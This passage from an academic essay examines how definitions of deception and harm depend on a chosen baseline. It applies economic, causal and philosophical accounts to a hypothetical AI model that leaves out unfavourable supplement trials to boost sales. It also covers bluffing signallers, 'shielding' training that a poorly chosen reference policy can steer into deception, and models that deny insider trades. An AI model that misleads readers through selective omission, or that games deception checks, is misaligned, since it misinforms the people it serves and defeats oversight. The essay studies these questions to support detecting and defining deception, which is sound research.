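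Leaving the reader at 0.15 counts as deception, even though it brings her closer to the truth, because the sender made the evidence against the supplement sound stronger than the sender believed it was. It was luck that the exaggeration moved the reader in the right direction. Still, someone who only wants readers to be well informed would prefer 0.15 to 0.30, so the measure suits questions about honesty better than questions about results.

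Eilat and Neeman's *Communication with endogenous deception costs* (2023) compares the receiver's belief with the one he should have formed if the sender had followed the convention he expects. In a version of its opening example, a supplement has a one-in-three chance of working. Sellers always recommend it if it works, and recommend it half the time if it doesn't. Buyers know this, so a recommendation raises their credence to 1/2.

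Under Eilat and Neeman's definition, a seller who recommends a useless supplement as often as buyers expect isn't deceiving them. Under Sobel's definition she is, because without her recommendation they would have known the supplement was useless. Eilat and Neeman's definition makes sense where everyone understands the convention, as with advertising slogans. It is hard to apply to AI answers, since few readers could estimate how often an assistant leaves out unfavourable trials.

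### Penalties that ignore what the speaker knew

If deception depends on what the speaker expected, anyone judging it has to find out what that expectation was. Bertomeu and Cheynel examine what happens when an enforcer can't find this out.

In their model, a sender wants a receiver to think well of something, as when a job applicant wants an employer to think she is able. The applicant knows roughly how able she is, but has to describe herself by her grades and degrees, which don't match ability perfectly. They call this mismatch *language noise*. She incurs a lying cost if her report differs from her actual credentials, and a deception cost if the employer's belief about her ability differs from her own.

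With a lying cost alone, an applicant whose grades overstate her ability will report them with the usual exaggeration. The employer can allow for the exaggeration, because every applicant does it, but he can't tell that her grades are misleading. A deception cost gives her a reason to correct for them.

Suppose the applicant's ability, the error in her knowledge of it and the language noise each have a variance of 1, and the lying cost has a weight of 1. Bertomeu and Cheynel's formulas imply that the employer's remaining uncertainty about her ability has a variance of 0.67 with no deception cost and 0.52 with a deception cost of weight 10. The variance can't fall below 0.50, because the applicant is unsure of her own ability.

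Now suppose the enforcer sees the report and the credentials but never learns what the applicant knew about her ability. The penalty has to be based on the best estimate someone could make from those two. An applicant with poor ability and flattering grades looks the same to the enforcer as one who earned her grades, so the penalty gives neither a reason to report differently from the other. Bertomeu and Cheynel prove that the report then depends only on the credentials. In the numerical example, the variance goes back to 0.67 however heavy the penalty is.

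They describe this as an extreme case, and the proof covers only equilibria in which reports and beliefs follow straight-line rules. An enforcer who eventually learns the truth can still penalise deception. The published heart-attack trials show that the claim about the supplement is false, so a regulator could compare readers' beliefs with the truth and penalise the selective answer. But this would also penalise an assistant that honestly didn't know.

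To tell the two apart, an auditor needs evidence of what the assistant had available, because an assistant that had read the heart-attack trials could write the same sentence about cholesterol as one that had never found them. It would help to have a log of the pages the assistant retrieved, or to ask it whether any trial had counted heart attacks. If it could name the trials when asked, it could have mentioned them in its original reply.

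### Every answer leaves something out

No reply can contain everything the assistant knows. If every omission makes an answer deceptive, the word stops being useful as a criticism.

But most omissions, such as the colour of the pills, don't change the belief in question, so they add nothing to the shortfall, while leaving out the heart-attack trials adds a lot. The shortfall also comes in degrees, so we can say that an answer that left 16% of readers mistaken fell short by one percentage point without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

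The US Federal Trade Commission, which regulates advertising, sets a threshold for deception. As Sobel describes its guidelines, a practice is deceptive only if it misleads consumers who are acting reasonably and has a *material* effect on them. In one of Sobel's examples, Kellogg's advertised that children who ate Frosted Mini-Wheats were 20% more attentive than children who skipped breakfast. In the company's study, half the children showed no improvement and only 10% improved significantly. The Commission argued that the claim was misleading, though not literally false. Sobel lists a complete description of the evidence as one alternative message, but adding one sentence about the children who didn't improve might have been enough.

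Limits on length are a better excuse. Bertomeu and Cheynel point out that there may not be enough words to describe a complicated situation fully, and that the listener may be unable to take in much detail. If a reader asks for one sentence, it is fair to compare the reply with the best single sentence. The assistant could have written, "It lowered cholesterol in one trial, but larger trials found that it didn't prevent heart attacks." That would leave 25% of readers believing the claim, so a one-sentence limit excuses only 10 of the 50 points.

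The fair comparison depends on who set the length limit. A reader who asked for a short answer accepted some loss of detail. But if the developer made every reply short to save money, the limit was the company's own choice, and the fairer comparison is the fuller answer, which leaves 15% of readers with the false belief.

A longer answer isn't always better. If the assistant described forty trials and put the heart-attack results in the middle, perhaps 30% of readers would form the false belief. The best honest answer is the one that leaves readers with the most accurate beliefs, and it may leave out a lot of information.

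### Silence as an alternative

An assistant that answers can be criticised for falling short of its best honest answer, but one that refuses can't, because it has given no answer to compare. This seems unfair to the assistant that answers, and it would give developers a reason to make their systems refuse.

The unfairness disappears if we score silence in the same way. Sobel's model can include silence as one of the sender's messages, and silence is deceptive if another message would have left the receiver closer to the truth. In the supplement case, 70% of readers believe the claim if they get no answer, compared with 15% if they get the best honest answer. The shortfall from silence is therefore 55 points, 5 more than for the selective answer. In the country with the good health page, 40% believe the claim after a refusal, so the shortfall from silence is 25 points and the selective answer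 is much worse than a refusal.

But scoring silence implies that a pharmacist on a train deceives a stranger if she sees him take out a bottle of the supplement and says nothing, because she could have corrected his belief. Hardly anyone would call that deception. We expect more of the assistant because the reader asked it a question and it offered to answer. As with the friend who promised to water the plants, that expectation comes from a view about what speakers owe their listeners, which we can't get by measuring beliefs.

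A selective answer may also deserve harsher judgment than an open refusal that leaves readers equally mistaken. After a refusal, the reader at least knows she still has no answer. The cholesterol reply looks like an answer, so she may stop searching.

### More than one best answer

Correcting one belief can make another worse. Suppose some readers learn that the supplement lowered cholesterol without preventing heart attacks, and wrongly conclude that lowering cholesterol never protects the heart. The assistant could add that statins, a common type of prescription drug, lower cholesterol and do prevent heart attacks. But that sentence might also revive some readers' faith in the supplement. With invented figures:

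| Answer | Believe the supplement prevents heart attacks | Believe lowering cholesterol never protects the heart |
|---|---|---|
| The actual reply | 65% | 10% |
| Adds the heart-attack trials | 15% | 30% |
| Adds the trials and the statins | 22% | 10% |

Neither of the longer answers is best on both questions. The actual reply still falls short, because the answer with the statins does better on one question and equally well on the other. So we can say that an answer fell short without first agreeing on a single best one. The size of the shortfall, though, depends on which answer we compare it with. On the supplement question, it is 50 points compared with one of the longer answers and 43 compared with the other.

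Sobel's guarantee that a sender can always avoid deception is also less reassuring here. It holds if we score all the possibilities together, because neither of the longer answers is then further from the truth than the other. If we score each question separately, the answer without the statins leaves readers worse informed about cholesterol than they could have been, and the answer with them leaves readers worse informed about the supplement. With only these three answers to choose from, the assistant would deceive readers about something whichever one it gave.

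Considering what the reader has to decide can settle some of these cases. The answer that leaves 15% of readers mistaken about the supplement is better for a healthy reader deciding whether to buy it. For a patient who already takes statins, the more dangerous mistake would be to stop taking them, so the answer that mentions statins is better even though it leaves more readers believing in the supplement. An assistant that doesn't know whether the reader takes statins could ask. If it has to answer immediately, the choice depends on how many of its readers take statins and how much worse it is to stop taking an effective drug than to waste money on a useless supplement.

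## Comparisons built into formal definitions of AI deception

Some definitions of deception seem to need no baseline. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, hold that a speaker deceives a target about a claim if three conditions are met:

1. The speaker intentionally causes the target's decision.
2. The target has a false belief about the claim.
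3. The speaker does not believe the claim.

Unlike Sobel's definition, this one doesn't mention other messages the speaker could have sent, but the word "intentionally" still involves a comparison. To test for intention, the researchers compare the speaker's *policy*, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, with another policy it could have followed, called the *reference policy*.

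Beliefs are also defined by behaviour. A target believes a claim if it acts as though it had seen that the claim is true, and would have acted differently if it had seen that the claim is false.

### A bluff that carries no information

One of their examples is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows which, but the target doesn't. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. The target gets 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone. The signaller gets 2 points if the target doesn't attack, and 1 point for doing what suits its type:

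| Signaller's type and action | Not attacked | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, defends | 3 | 1 |
| Strong, retreats | 2 | 0 |
| Weak, defends | 2 | 0 |
| Weak, retreats | 3 | 1 |

In equilibrium the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. Neither can do better by changing only its own policy.

Suppose a weak signaller defends and the target doesn't attack. The target would also have held back if it had seen that the signaller was strong, but it would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. It therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller doesn't believe it is strong. (The paper has "weak" here, but the third condition requires "strong".) If the signaller also intended the target's decision, it deceived the target.

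Yet the target has learned nothing. Both types defend, so seeing the signaller defend leaves the target's credence that it is strong at 0.9.

| Baseline, when the signaller is weak | Target's credence that it is strong | Difference from the actual 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the signal | 0.9 | 0 |
| No signal | 0.9 | 0 |
| Honest policy (defend if strong, retreat if weak) | 0 | +0.9 |

Neither Skyrms's definition nor the regret score would classify this signaller as deceptive, because both use the target's prior belief as the baseline. A difference appears only in comparison with the honest policy, which Sahbane and colleagues use as the reference in their intention test.

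### What the signaller wanted

The idea behind the test is that you intend an outcome if knowing it would happen anyway would make you willing to act differently. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob wouldn't light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he still would if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

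For a single outcome, the main condition is:

*expected utility of the actual policy ≤ expected utility of the reference policy, with the outcome held fixed*

"Held fixed" means the outcome is whatever the actual policy would have produced. Holding it fixed must also be necessary, so an outcome doesn't count if the reference policy was already just as good without fixing it.

In the war game, always defending earns the signaller 2 points for not being attacked, plus 1 point in the 90% of cases where it is strong, for an average of 2.9. The honest policy averages 2.8, because the target attacks whenever the signaller is weak. If the target never attacked under either policy, the honest policy would earn 3.0 and be the better choice. The signaller therefore bluffed to avoid an attack, which means it intended the target's decision not to attack.

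A signaller can also count as non-deceptive under this test when its target is just as badly mistaken. Suppose the payoffs change so that weak signallers also like defending. Always defending now earns 3.0, and the honest policy earns only 2.9 even with no attack. The signaller would defend regardless of what the target did, so the target's decision is a side effect, like the damage to Alice's car. The target's credence is still 0.9 higher than under the honest policy, but that gap is not enough for deception under this definition, which also requires a motive.

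### Changing the reference policy

Now go back to the original payoffs and compare always defending with always retreating.

| Reference policy | Expected utility in the game | With "not attacked" held fixed | Does the signaller, which earns 2.9, intend not to be attacked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2.8 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Always retreat | 0.1 | 2.1 | No |

If the reference is always retreating, the intention test fails and the signaller does not count as deceptive, even though its behaviour and the target's false belief are unchanged. The test fails because a strong signaller dislikes retreating even when nobody attacks it, which gives the signaller a second reason to prefer always defending.

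This result depends on averaging over strong and weak signallers. Sahbane and colleagues assume that agents maximise expected utility, and Ward and colleagues' 2024 definition explicitly compares expected utilities. But Sahbane and colleagues' algorithm for detecting deception goes through the possible situations one at a time, and they don't specify whether its intention test averages over them. If we look only at the weak signaller and rule out an attack, retreating earns 3 and defending earns 2. The weak signaller then counts as intending the target's decision, even when the reference is to always retreat. With averaging, it doesn't count as intending that decision, but only because strong signallers have an innocent reason to defend.

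Ward and colleagues allow for agents that act for several reasons by holding more than one outcome fixed. Their example is Alice, who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her taxes, and wouldn't give for any one of these reasons alone. In the war game, we could treat "acted as its type prefers" as a separate outcome and hold that fixed as well. Always retreating then earns 2.9, the same as always defending, and the signaller again counts as intending the target's decision. So the verdict can depend on whether the model of the game includes that outcome as a separate variable.

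Even when the reference answer is honest, a test for intent can fail if the assistant has more than one motive. Suppose the supplement assistant gets 1 point for each sale and 0.1 for a short reply, and that everyone who believes the claim buys the supplement. The selective answer scores 0.75 per reader (0.65 from sales and 0.1 for brevity). The best honest answer is longer and scores 0.15. With sales held fixed at 65%, the honest answer scores 0.65, which is still below 0.75, so the assistant doesn't count as intending the sales. Yet sales account for 0.50 of the selective answer's 0.60 advantage. If both sales and brevity are held fixed, the two answers score the same, and the assistant counts as intending both. A test that holds only one outcome fixed would let a developer clear a deceptive assistant by giving it a small bonus for brevity.

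The reference policy comes from earlier work on intention in general. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare an action with a *reference set* of alternatives. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) points out that this set can include every possible action or just one. The definition of intent in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) also uses a set of alternative decisions.

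Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is not working. If the alternative is another job at the same pay that would please his parents, he intends only to impress her, because he would have had the money either way. They suggest choosing the reference set of alternatives based on what the agent would do by default, what others expect of it, or what society regards as the moral choice, and accept that people may disagree.

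For an AI answer, the default might be silence, the expected behaviour an ordinary neutral answer, and the moral choice the best honest answer. Choosing silence brings back the problem of preemption. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if, as the agent sees it, the outcome would not have happened but for its decision. So if an assistant repeats the seller's false claim, knowing that the seller's page would have convinced the reader anyway, it didn't intentionally cause her belief compared with silence. It may have done so compared with an honest answer that would have persuaded her otherwise.

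### A reference policy that changes during training

Sahbane and colleagues use their definition to train agents that don't deceive. Their method, called *shielding*, starts with a policy known to be safe as the reference. Whenever training produces a better-performing policy, the shield checks whether that policy is deceptive compared with the current reference. If it isn't, it becomes the new reference.

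If the war game starts with the honest policy, the shield blocks always defending and the signaller stays honest. But an engineer might start with always retreating, which looks safe because a weak signaller that retreats is never mistaken for a strong one. If the shield then compares expected utilities and holds only the target's decision fixed, it accepts always defending, which earns 2.9 against 2.1 for always retreating. The deceptive policy becomes the reference for every later check, and training won't return to the honest policy, which earns only 2.8.

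In their experiments, shielding found the best honest policy in both games. Another method, which removes the signaller's influence on the target during training, also produced honesty in the war game. It failed in the second game because the signaller could earn points only by influencing the target's guess about a number, so the agent learned nothing. Shielding worked there because it still lets the signaller inform the target. But the researchers acknowledge that shielding needs a safe policy to start from and that nobody knows whether it will reliably reach good safe policies.

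One precaution would be to keep the honest policy in the reference set permanently. A policy of always defending would then fail the shield's check even if the set also included a policy of always retreating, because one reference policy that does at least as well with the outcome fixed is enough to show intention.

However, adding policies to the comparison set can remove an outcome from those an agent counts as intending. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist who funds a programme of five schools and four clinics. If the only alternative is doing nothing, he intends to support both. If a programme of two schools and five clinics is added, he intends to support only the schools, because he would switch to the second programme if the five schools were guaranteed whatever he chose.

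### Telling a model that the outcome is already certain

Because a language model doesn't come with a table of payoffs, Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour. Under this definition, an agent intended an outcome if it acts differently once that outcome is certain. They tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call the emergency services and not self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues conclude that it had intended to get an ambulance to the user.

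In another example from Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied naively, as they put it, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. More likely, the model refused because the extra sentence drew attention to the danger.

The same thing could happen with the supplement. If we told the assistant that its readers already believed the claim, it might mention the heart-attack trials to correct them. That change wouldn't show that it had originally intended to make them believe the claim. The comparison works only if the added sentence makes the outcome certain without giving the assistant another reason to change its answer.

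### Incentives to deceive, without intention

An earlier definition doesn't mention intention at all. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, ask whether a signaller in equilibrium has an *incentive to deceive* a target. It does if:

1. Some policy that is worse for the signaller would have led the target to decide differently, once the target had adjusted to it.
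2. The signaller would have no such influence if the target could see the truth directly.
3. The target's actual decisions differ from those it would make if it could see the truth.

This definition makes two comparisons. It compares the signaller's policy with one that is worse for the signaller to establish influence, and the target with someone who can see the truth to establish deception. In the war game, the honest policy is worse for the signaller and would have led the target to attack whenever the signaller was weak. One such policy is enough to establish influence, so we can't clear the signaller by using a policy of always retreating as the comparison instead.

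The target doesn't have to become more mistaken than before. In another game, an AI system predicts whether a diamond is still in a vault, and its reward depends on the prediction's accuracy, not on whether a human can understand it. The system reports the location in coordinates too precise for the human to understand, so the human's credence that the diamond is there stays at 0.5. By this definition, the system has an incentive to deceive because it could have reported the location in plain words, even though it gains nothing from the human's confusion.

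The definition can also apply to a system that doesn't know the truth. In a third game, an AI system's goal is to prevent a nuclear launch, and it can either pass on an intelligence report it hasn't read or withhold it. If an incoming attack is more likely than not, the human would launch without the report, so the system passes it on. If an attack is less likely than not, the human wouldn't launch without the report, so the system withholds it. The system has an incentive to deceive only in the second case.

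Ward and colleagues chose this broad definition because ruling out every such incentive would give strong assurance in dangerous settings. They note that a definition based on honesty, in the sense of accurately signaling one's own beliefs, would exclude the withheld report. But a system could satisfy some definitions of honesty by manipulating its own beliefs. The 2022 definition uses the truth for comparison, so ignorance doesn't excuse the supplement assistant that searched badly if another policy, such as linking to a register of trials, would have changed what readers did.

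### What "induce" leaves open

*AI Deception*, a survey of the field by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), also defines deception without referring to intention, as behaviour that induces false beliefs and benefits the system. In the formal definition, a receiver gets a signal, forms a belief and then acts. The signal is deceptive if the action is rational given that belief, the action actually or potentially benefits the signaller, and the receiver's belief, which needn't be false, doesn't match the signaller's.

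Because of this last condition, an answer can count as deceptive even if it leaves the reader with a more accurate belief than the assistant's. The same is true of Bertomeu and Cheynel's deception cost.

The formal conditions also don't require the signal to have changed the receiver's belief. They can all be met when a reader who was already convinced buys the supplement after reading the selective answer. To exclude this case, we have to take "induce" to mean that she would otherwise have believed something else, and then specify what "otherwise" refers to. We also have to specify what the signaller's benefit is compared with.

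The choice of comparison changes the result for the weak signaller in the war game. With no signal, the target would have had the same belief and still wouldn't have attacked, so by that comparison the signal induced no false belief and gained nothing. Under the honest policy, the target would have known that the signaller was weak and would have attacked, so by that comparison the signaller induced a false belief and gained a point (2 instead of 1). Chen and colleagues don't specify which comparison they mean.

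They come closest when they distinguish deception from *hallucination*, or made-up content. They suggest that false output counts as deception if it becomes more likely the more it benefits the system, recurs in similar situations, and affects the receiver's beliefs and actions in ways "measurable through controlled interventions". A controlled intervention needs a control group, so an experimenter would still have to decide whether to give that group no answer, a neutral answer or an honest one.

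Testing whether a falsehood becomes more likely when it is advantageous requires a different kind of comparison, between the system's behaviour in one situation and in another. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, explains why this matters with the example of a system that tosses two coins. One coin determines whether it trades on insider information, and the other determines whether it will admit to doing so. A quarter of the time it trades and doesn't admit it. This looks like a cover-up, but the second coin determines whether the system admits the trade, regardless of how that would affect anyone's beliefs.

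Shkolnikov's test compares two falsehoods: denying a trade that happened and confessing to one that didn't. Only the denial protects the model's gains. If the model favours the denial but not the false confession, that is evidence that the benefit of misleading someone affects what it reports. If it favours both equally, it may simply be inaccurate.

We could test the supplement assistant in a similar way, with questions where the trial it tends to leave out is sometimes favourable to the product and sometimes unfavourable. If it earns money from sales and leaves out mainly the unfavourable trials, the omissions look strategic. If it leaves out both kinds equally often, they look more like carelessness. In either case, the selective answer would leave 65% of its readers believing the false claim.

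## The same choice in theories of harm

Unlike an intent to deceive, harm depends on how things go for the other person, and it can be unintended. Philosophers who define harm have therefore had to argue directly about what that person's situation should be compared with. Much of what they found also applies to false beliefs if we treat having an accurate belief as a way of being well off.

### Four accounts of harm

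Most of the debate concerns the *counterfactual comparative account*. Carlson (2018) gives the standard wording, which is that an event harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off on balance had it not occurred. The *temporal account* compares her with how she was before. A *norm-based* account compares her with how she would be if others had done what they owed her. On a *non-comparative* account, she suffers harm if she is badly off, whatever the alternatives were.

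| Account of harm | Nearest comparison for beliefs | Supplement case |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Prior baseline | +5 points |
| Counterfactual | No-answer baseline | −5 points |
| Norm-based | Honest-answer baseline | +50 points |
| Non-comparative | None: the belief error itself | 65% |

None of these matches is exact. The temporal account needs an earlier state, and there may not be one. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, describes a patient born with a painful condition. The patient has never been better off, so on the temporal account the patient suffers no harm. Similarly, a reader who first heard of the supplement today has no earlier belief about it. A researcher could assign her a credence of 0.5, but that would be inventing the baseline.

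The counterfactual account compares what happened to the reader with what would have happened otherwise, and the assistant would not necessarily have stayed silent. If it would have given the honest answer had it not given the selective one, the figure to subtract is 15%, not 70%.

Under a norm-based account, the honest answer is the right comparison only if the assistant owes its readers the best answer it can give. If it owes them only a fair summary of the evidence, the reference answer is a better comparison. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) takes this approach to medicine and would compare a negligent decision with a standard clinical policy.

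A non-comparative account of harm needs a threshold for what counts as badly off. Unruh's test case is a professor with a very high IQ who takes a drug that lowers it by a few points. She seems to have suffered harm, but she is still very intelligent. Similarly, an answer that raises a reader's credence in a false claim from 0.01 to 0.10 makes her ten times as confident in it, but hardly leaves her badly mistaken.

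### Worse off than before

Petersen (2020), in *Harm and Criminalization*, compares several baselines and argues that the counterfactual one gives the best understanding of when one person harms another, though it has problems of its own. Suppose someone breaks your finger, and in the closest alternative a third person would have broken all ten. By the counterfactual baseline, he hasn't harmed you. (This is preemption again, with fingers in place of beliefs.)

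The temporal account gives the right verdict in the finger case, but it has trouble with people who were already badly off. In Northcott's example, someone stops a surgeon from curing your blindness. You are no worse off than before, so on this account you were not harmed. The same problem arises with the supplement reader who was convinced before reading the answer.

Unruh thinks critics have dismissed the temporal account too quickly because they confuse whether someone is in a state of harm with whether someone else harmed her. For a patient like Immerman's, whose treatment only slows her decline, the temporal account correctly implies that she suffers harm, but it implies nothing about whether the doctor harmed her.

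Unruh adds a non-comparative clause to cover the patient who was born in pain. On this account, a person suffers harm if she has less well-being than before, or if she is in a bad state at all. Someone whose terrible toothache has become mild is then in a state of harm, because it still hurts, and has also received a benefit, because it hurts less. Unruh refuses to add the harm and the benefit together, because they have different baselines.

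This suits beliefs quite well. A reader whose credence in the false claim drops from 0.9 to 0.6 is still mistaken but better informed than she was, and these two facts need not be combined into one number. The account also covers the convinced reader, who is badly mistaken even though her belief didn't change. But the accusation "the answer misled her" is about what the answer did, and Unruh leaves that question to a separate theory. Unruh suggests that the counterfactual account appeals to people because it captures their intuitions about who did the harming. So this defence does little to support using the prior baseline to accuse an assistant of misleading someone.

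*What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou 2024) gives a more helpful account, on which an event harms a person if and only if it *causes* her to be worse off than before. So an AI answer isn't to blame if an advertisement made readers' beliefs worse. Zhou relies on common-sense causal judgments rather than a particular theory of causation, and assumes that simple but-for theories are false. An assistant that tells a reader a falsehood can then cause her belief even in preemption cases, where something else would have given her the same belief anyway.

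In the supplement case, readers inferred the false claim from what the assistant told them, so Zhou's account would probably count the answer as misleading those who changed their minds. The drawback is that an answer can do a lot of damage that the account doesn't count. A reader who was about to learn the truth, but stopped looking because of the answer, is no worse off than before.

### The golf clubs

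The best-known problem for the counterfactual account arises even without rival causes. Batman buys a set of golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker convinces Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman's decision harmed Robin. Almost everyone finds this wrong. Batman failed to do Robin a favour, which is different from harming him.

In the version by Richens and colleagues, Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. She hasn't harmed him if she is a friend who considered it and decided not to, but she has if she is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs. In both cases Alice does the same thing and Bob ends up without clubs, but the clerk owes them to him.

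Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give examples that fall between the friend and the clerk. Suppose Batman is a professional golfer, Robin has been his caddy for years, and Batman has bought him clubs at the start of every season. Robin hasn't paid for anything, yet it now sounds plausible that he is harmed if Batman doesn't buy him clubs one season. In another of their examples, a customer who decides not to tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in countries where nobody expects one.

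An assistant that leaves a false belief uncorrected could be in any of these positions. Suppose a reader writes that she takes the supplement to prevent heart attacks and asks which shop nearby sells it. The assistant gives her the address she asked for and doesn't mention the trials. If the assistant belongs to a retailer, it seems to be in the same position as Batman, who could have done something nice and didn't.

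The readers in the running case asked whether the supplement prevents heart attacks. The assistant took the question and replied as if answering it, so it is in the same position as the clerk. The readers may not have paid any money, but they gave up searching because they thought they had their answer.

The caddy and waiter examples suggest that the reader's expectations could change the judgment in the shop-address case. If the assistant has corrected her health mistakes for months, or if a hospital runs it, she has some reason to take silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. But expectations are an unreliable standard. If assistants routinely left out unfavourable trials, readers would eventually stop expecting to hear about them, and by that standard the omissions would become harmless, much like not tipping in a country where nobody does. Bob's claim to his clubs is stronger than an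 expectation, because he would be entitled to them even if everyone knew that the shop cheated.

### Klocksiem's reply

The philosopher Justin Klocksiem defends the counterfactual account against the Batman example in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022). He separates the existence of harm from responsibility for it. In his view, Robin suffers harm by missing out on the clubs, but Batman doesn't *do* harm to him.

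*Doing Harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg 2023) sets out the principles behind this. To do harm, a person must be responsible for a *final* harm, which makes someone worse off directly rather than through a further event. Stubbing a toe isn't a final harm, but the pain that follows is. A person is causally responsible for a final harm if he starts the chain of events leading to it or contributes enough to that chain. He is morally responsible if he causes the harm in breach of a duty, or fails in a duty to prevent it or make it less severe. Batman's role was passive and he broke no duty, so he is neither causally nor morally responsible.

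At first, this gives sensible results for the assistant. It doesn't harm the shop-address reader by leaving her belief uncorrected, unless it had a duty to correct her. But if it answers a direct question selectively, it actively contributes to a false belief and probably also breaches a duty.

Carlson and colleagues raise three objections, and the last is serious for AI answers. The first is about grammar. Someone who performs a kick kicks, and someone who gives a shout shouts. So if Batman's decision is a harm to Robin, and Batman made it, then surely he did harm to Robin.

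They also argue that Klocksiem needs Robin to suffer some final harm, and can find one only by counting non-events, such as Robin's *not* being as happy as the clubs would have made him. If non-events count, a man who receives $50 suffers harm from not receiving $1,000. A reader of an excellent answer would likewise suffer harm from every useful fact it left out.

Their remaining objection changes the story so that Batman has two sets of clubs, one superb and one very good. He gives Robin the very good set, but if he hadn't, he would have given him the superb one. Handing over clubs is active, so Klocksiem's principles imply that Batman harmed Robin. They also imply that he would have done no harm by keeping both sets, since that would have been passive. Carlson and colleagues call this absurd, because the gift left Robin much better off than he would have been with no clubs.

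Suppose an assistant gives an answer that leaves 20% of readers believing the false claim, when it would otherwise have given the one that leaves 15%. By the same reasoning, it has done harm, while an assistant that refused to answer and left 70% believing the claim would not have, provided it had no duty to answer. Klocksiem could reply that an assistant that invites questions does have a duty to answer them. But then the duty determines the verdict, and the distinction between active and passive contributions has little effect on it.

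### Making the default an input

Richens and colleagues want AI systems that can take harm into account when they choose what to do, so they need a definition that a computer can evaluate. They build the dispute over golf clubs into it by requiring whoever asks about harm to specify a *default action*. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Choose the default action with which to compare the actual one.
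2. Give each outcome a utility, which measures how good it is for the person affected.
3. Use a causal model to work out what would have happened to this same person under the default, given everything that did happen to her.
4. If she would have had more utility under the default, the harm is the difference. If not, the harm is zero.

When more than one outcome was possible under the default, the harm is an average:

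*harm = average of max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)*

The formula for benefit is the same, but with the two utilities swapped. Because the formula replaces negative numbers with zero, gains to some people can't offset losses to others.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A gentle treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A risky one cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% survive. But the gentle treatment never kills anyone who would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0. Of all patients given the risky treatment, 10% are killed by it and would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1. Its expected benefit is also larger by 0.1 (0.4 against 0.3), so the survival rates are equal.

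To apply this to beliefs, we can set a reader's utility to 1 if she rejects the false claim about the supplement and 0 if she believes it. Harm is then the share of readers who believe the claim after the selective answer but would have rejected it under the default. The group percentages don't determine this share exactly, so the table gives its possible range.

| Default action | Expected harm | Expected benefit |
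|---|---|---|
| Give no answer | 0 to 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.35 |
| Give the reference answer | 0.20 to 0.55 | 0 to 0.35 |
| Give the best honest answer | 0.50 to 0.65 | 0 to 0.15 |
| Give the selective answer | 0 | 0 |

In every row, benefit minus harm equals the change in average utility. With no answer as the default that change is 0.05, the familiar 5-point improvement, but up to 30 readers in a hundred may have paid for it with a false belief. (Dividing these harms by 0.65 gives the probability of necessity for a reader who believes the claim.)

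The last row shows why it matters who chooses the default. If a company chooses its assistant's usual behaviour as the default, that behaviour will never count as harmful.

The table has no row for the prior baseline because a default has to be something the assistant could have done, and the reader's earlier belief isn't an action. In the causal model, that belief is part of the background, which no choice of answer can affect.

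An AI system can subtract this harm from utility, after multiplying it by a weight that sets how strongly the system avoids harm. With a weight of 1, the gentle treatment scores 0.8 and the risky one 0.7. With "no answer" as the default, the selective answer scores 0.35 if it convinced nobody of the false claim, and 0.05 if it convinced 30 out of 100 readers. A developer who has only the group percentages might have to assume the worst case. Richens and colleagues discuss how to calculate an upper bound on harm for this purpose.

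### A default level

Beckers and colleagues set a default *utility* in place of a default action. Utilities run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. An act harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. Her actual utility is below the default level.
2. The act, rather than some alternative act, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

It *strictly* harms her if, in addition, the alternative wouldn't really have left her with something worse.

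That extra condition matters for one of their main examples. A self-driving car finds a stationary vehicle in its path and swerves into the safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob. His utility is 0.5, compared with 0 if the car had hit the vehicle and 1 if he had escaped injury. If the default utility is 1, the car harmed him, but it didn't strictly harm him if its only alternative was to drive straight on. Bob objects that the car could have alerted him and he would have steered to safety. If he is right, it strictly harmed him. He and the manufacturer disagree about which options should count as alternatives.

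A similar dispute can arise over the selective answer. If the percentages in the supplement case are one reader's credences, and her utility is 1 minus her credence in the false claim, then her utility falls from 0.40 before she asked to 0.35 after the selective answer. It would have been 0.30 after her own search and 0.85 after the honest answer.

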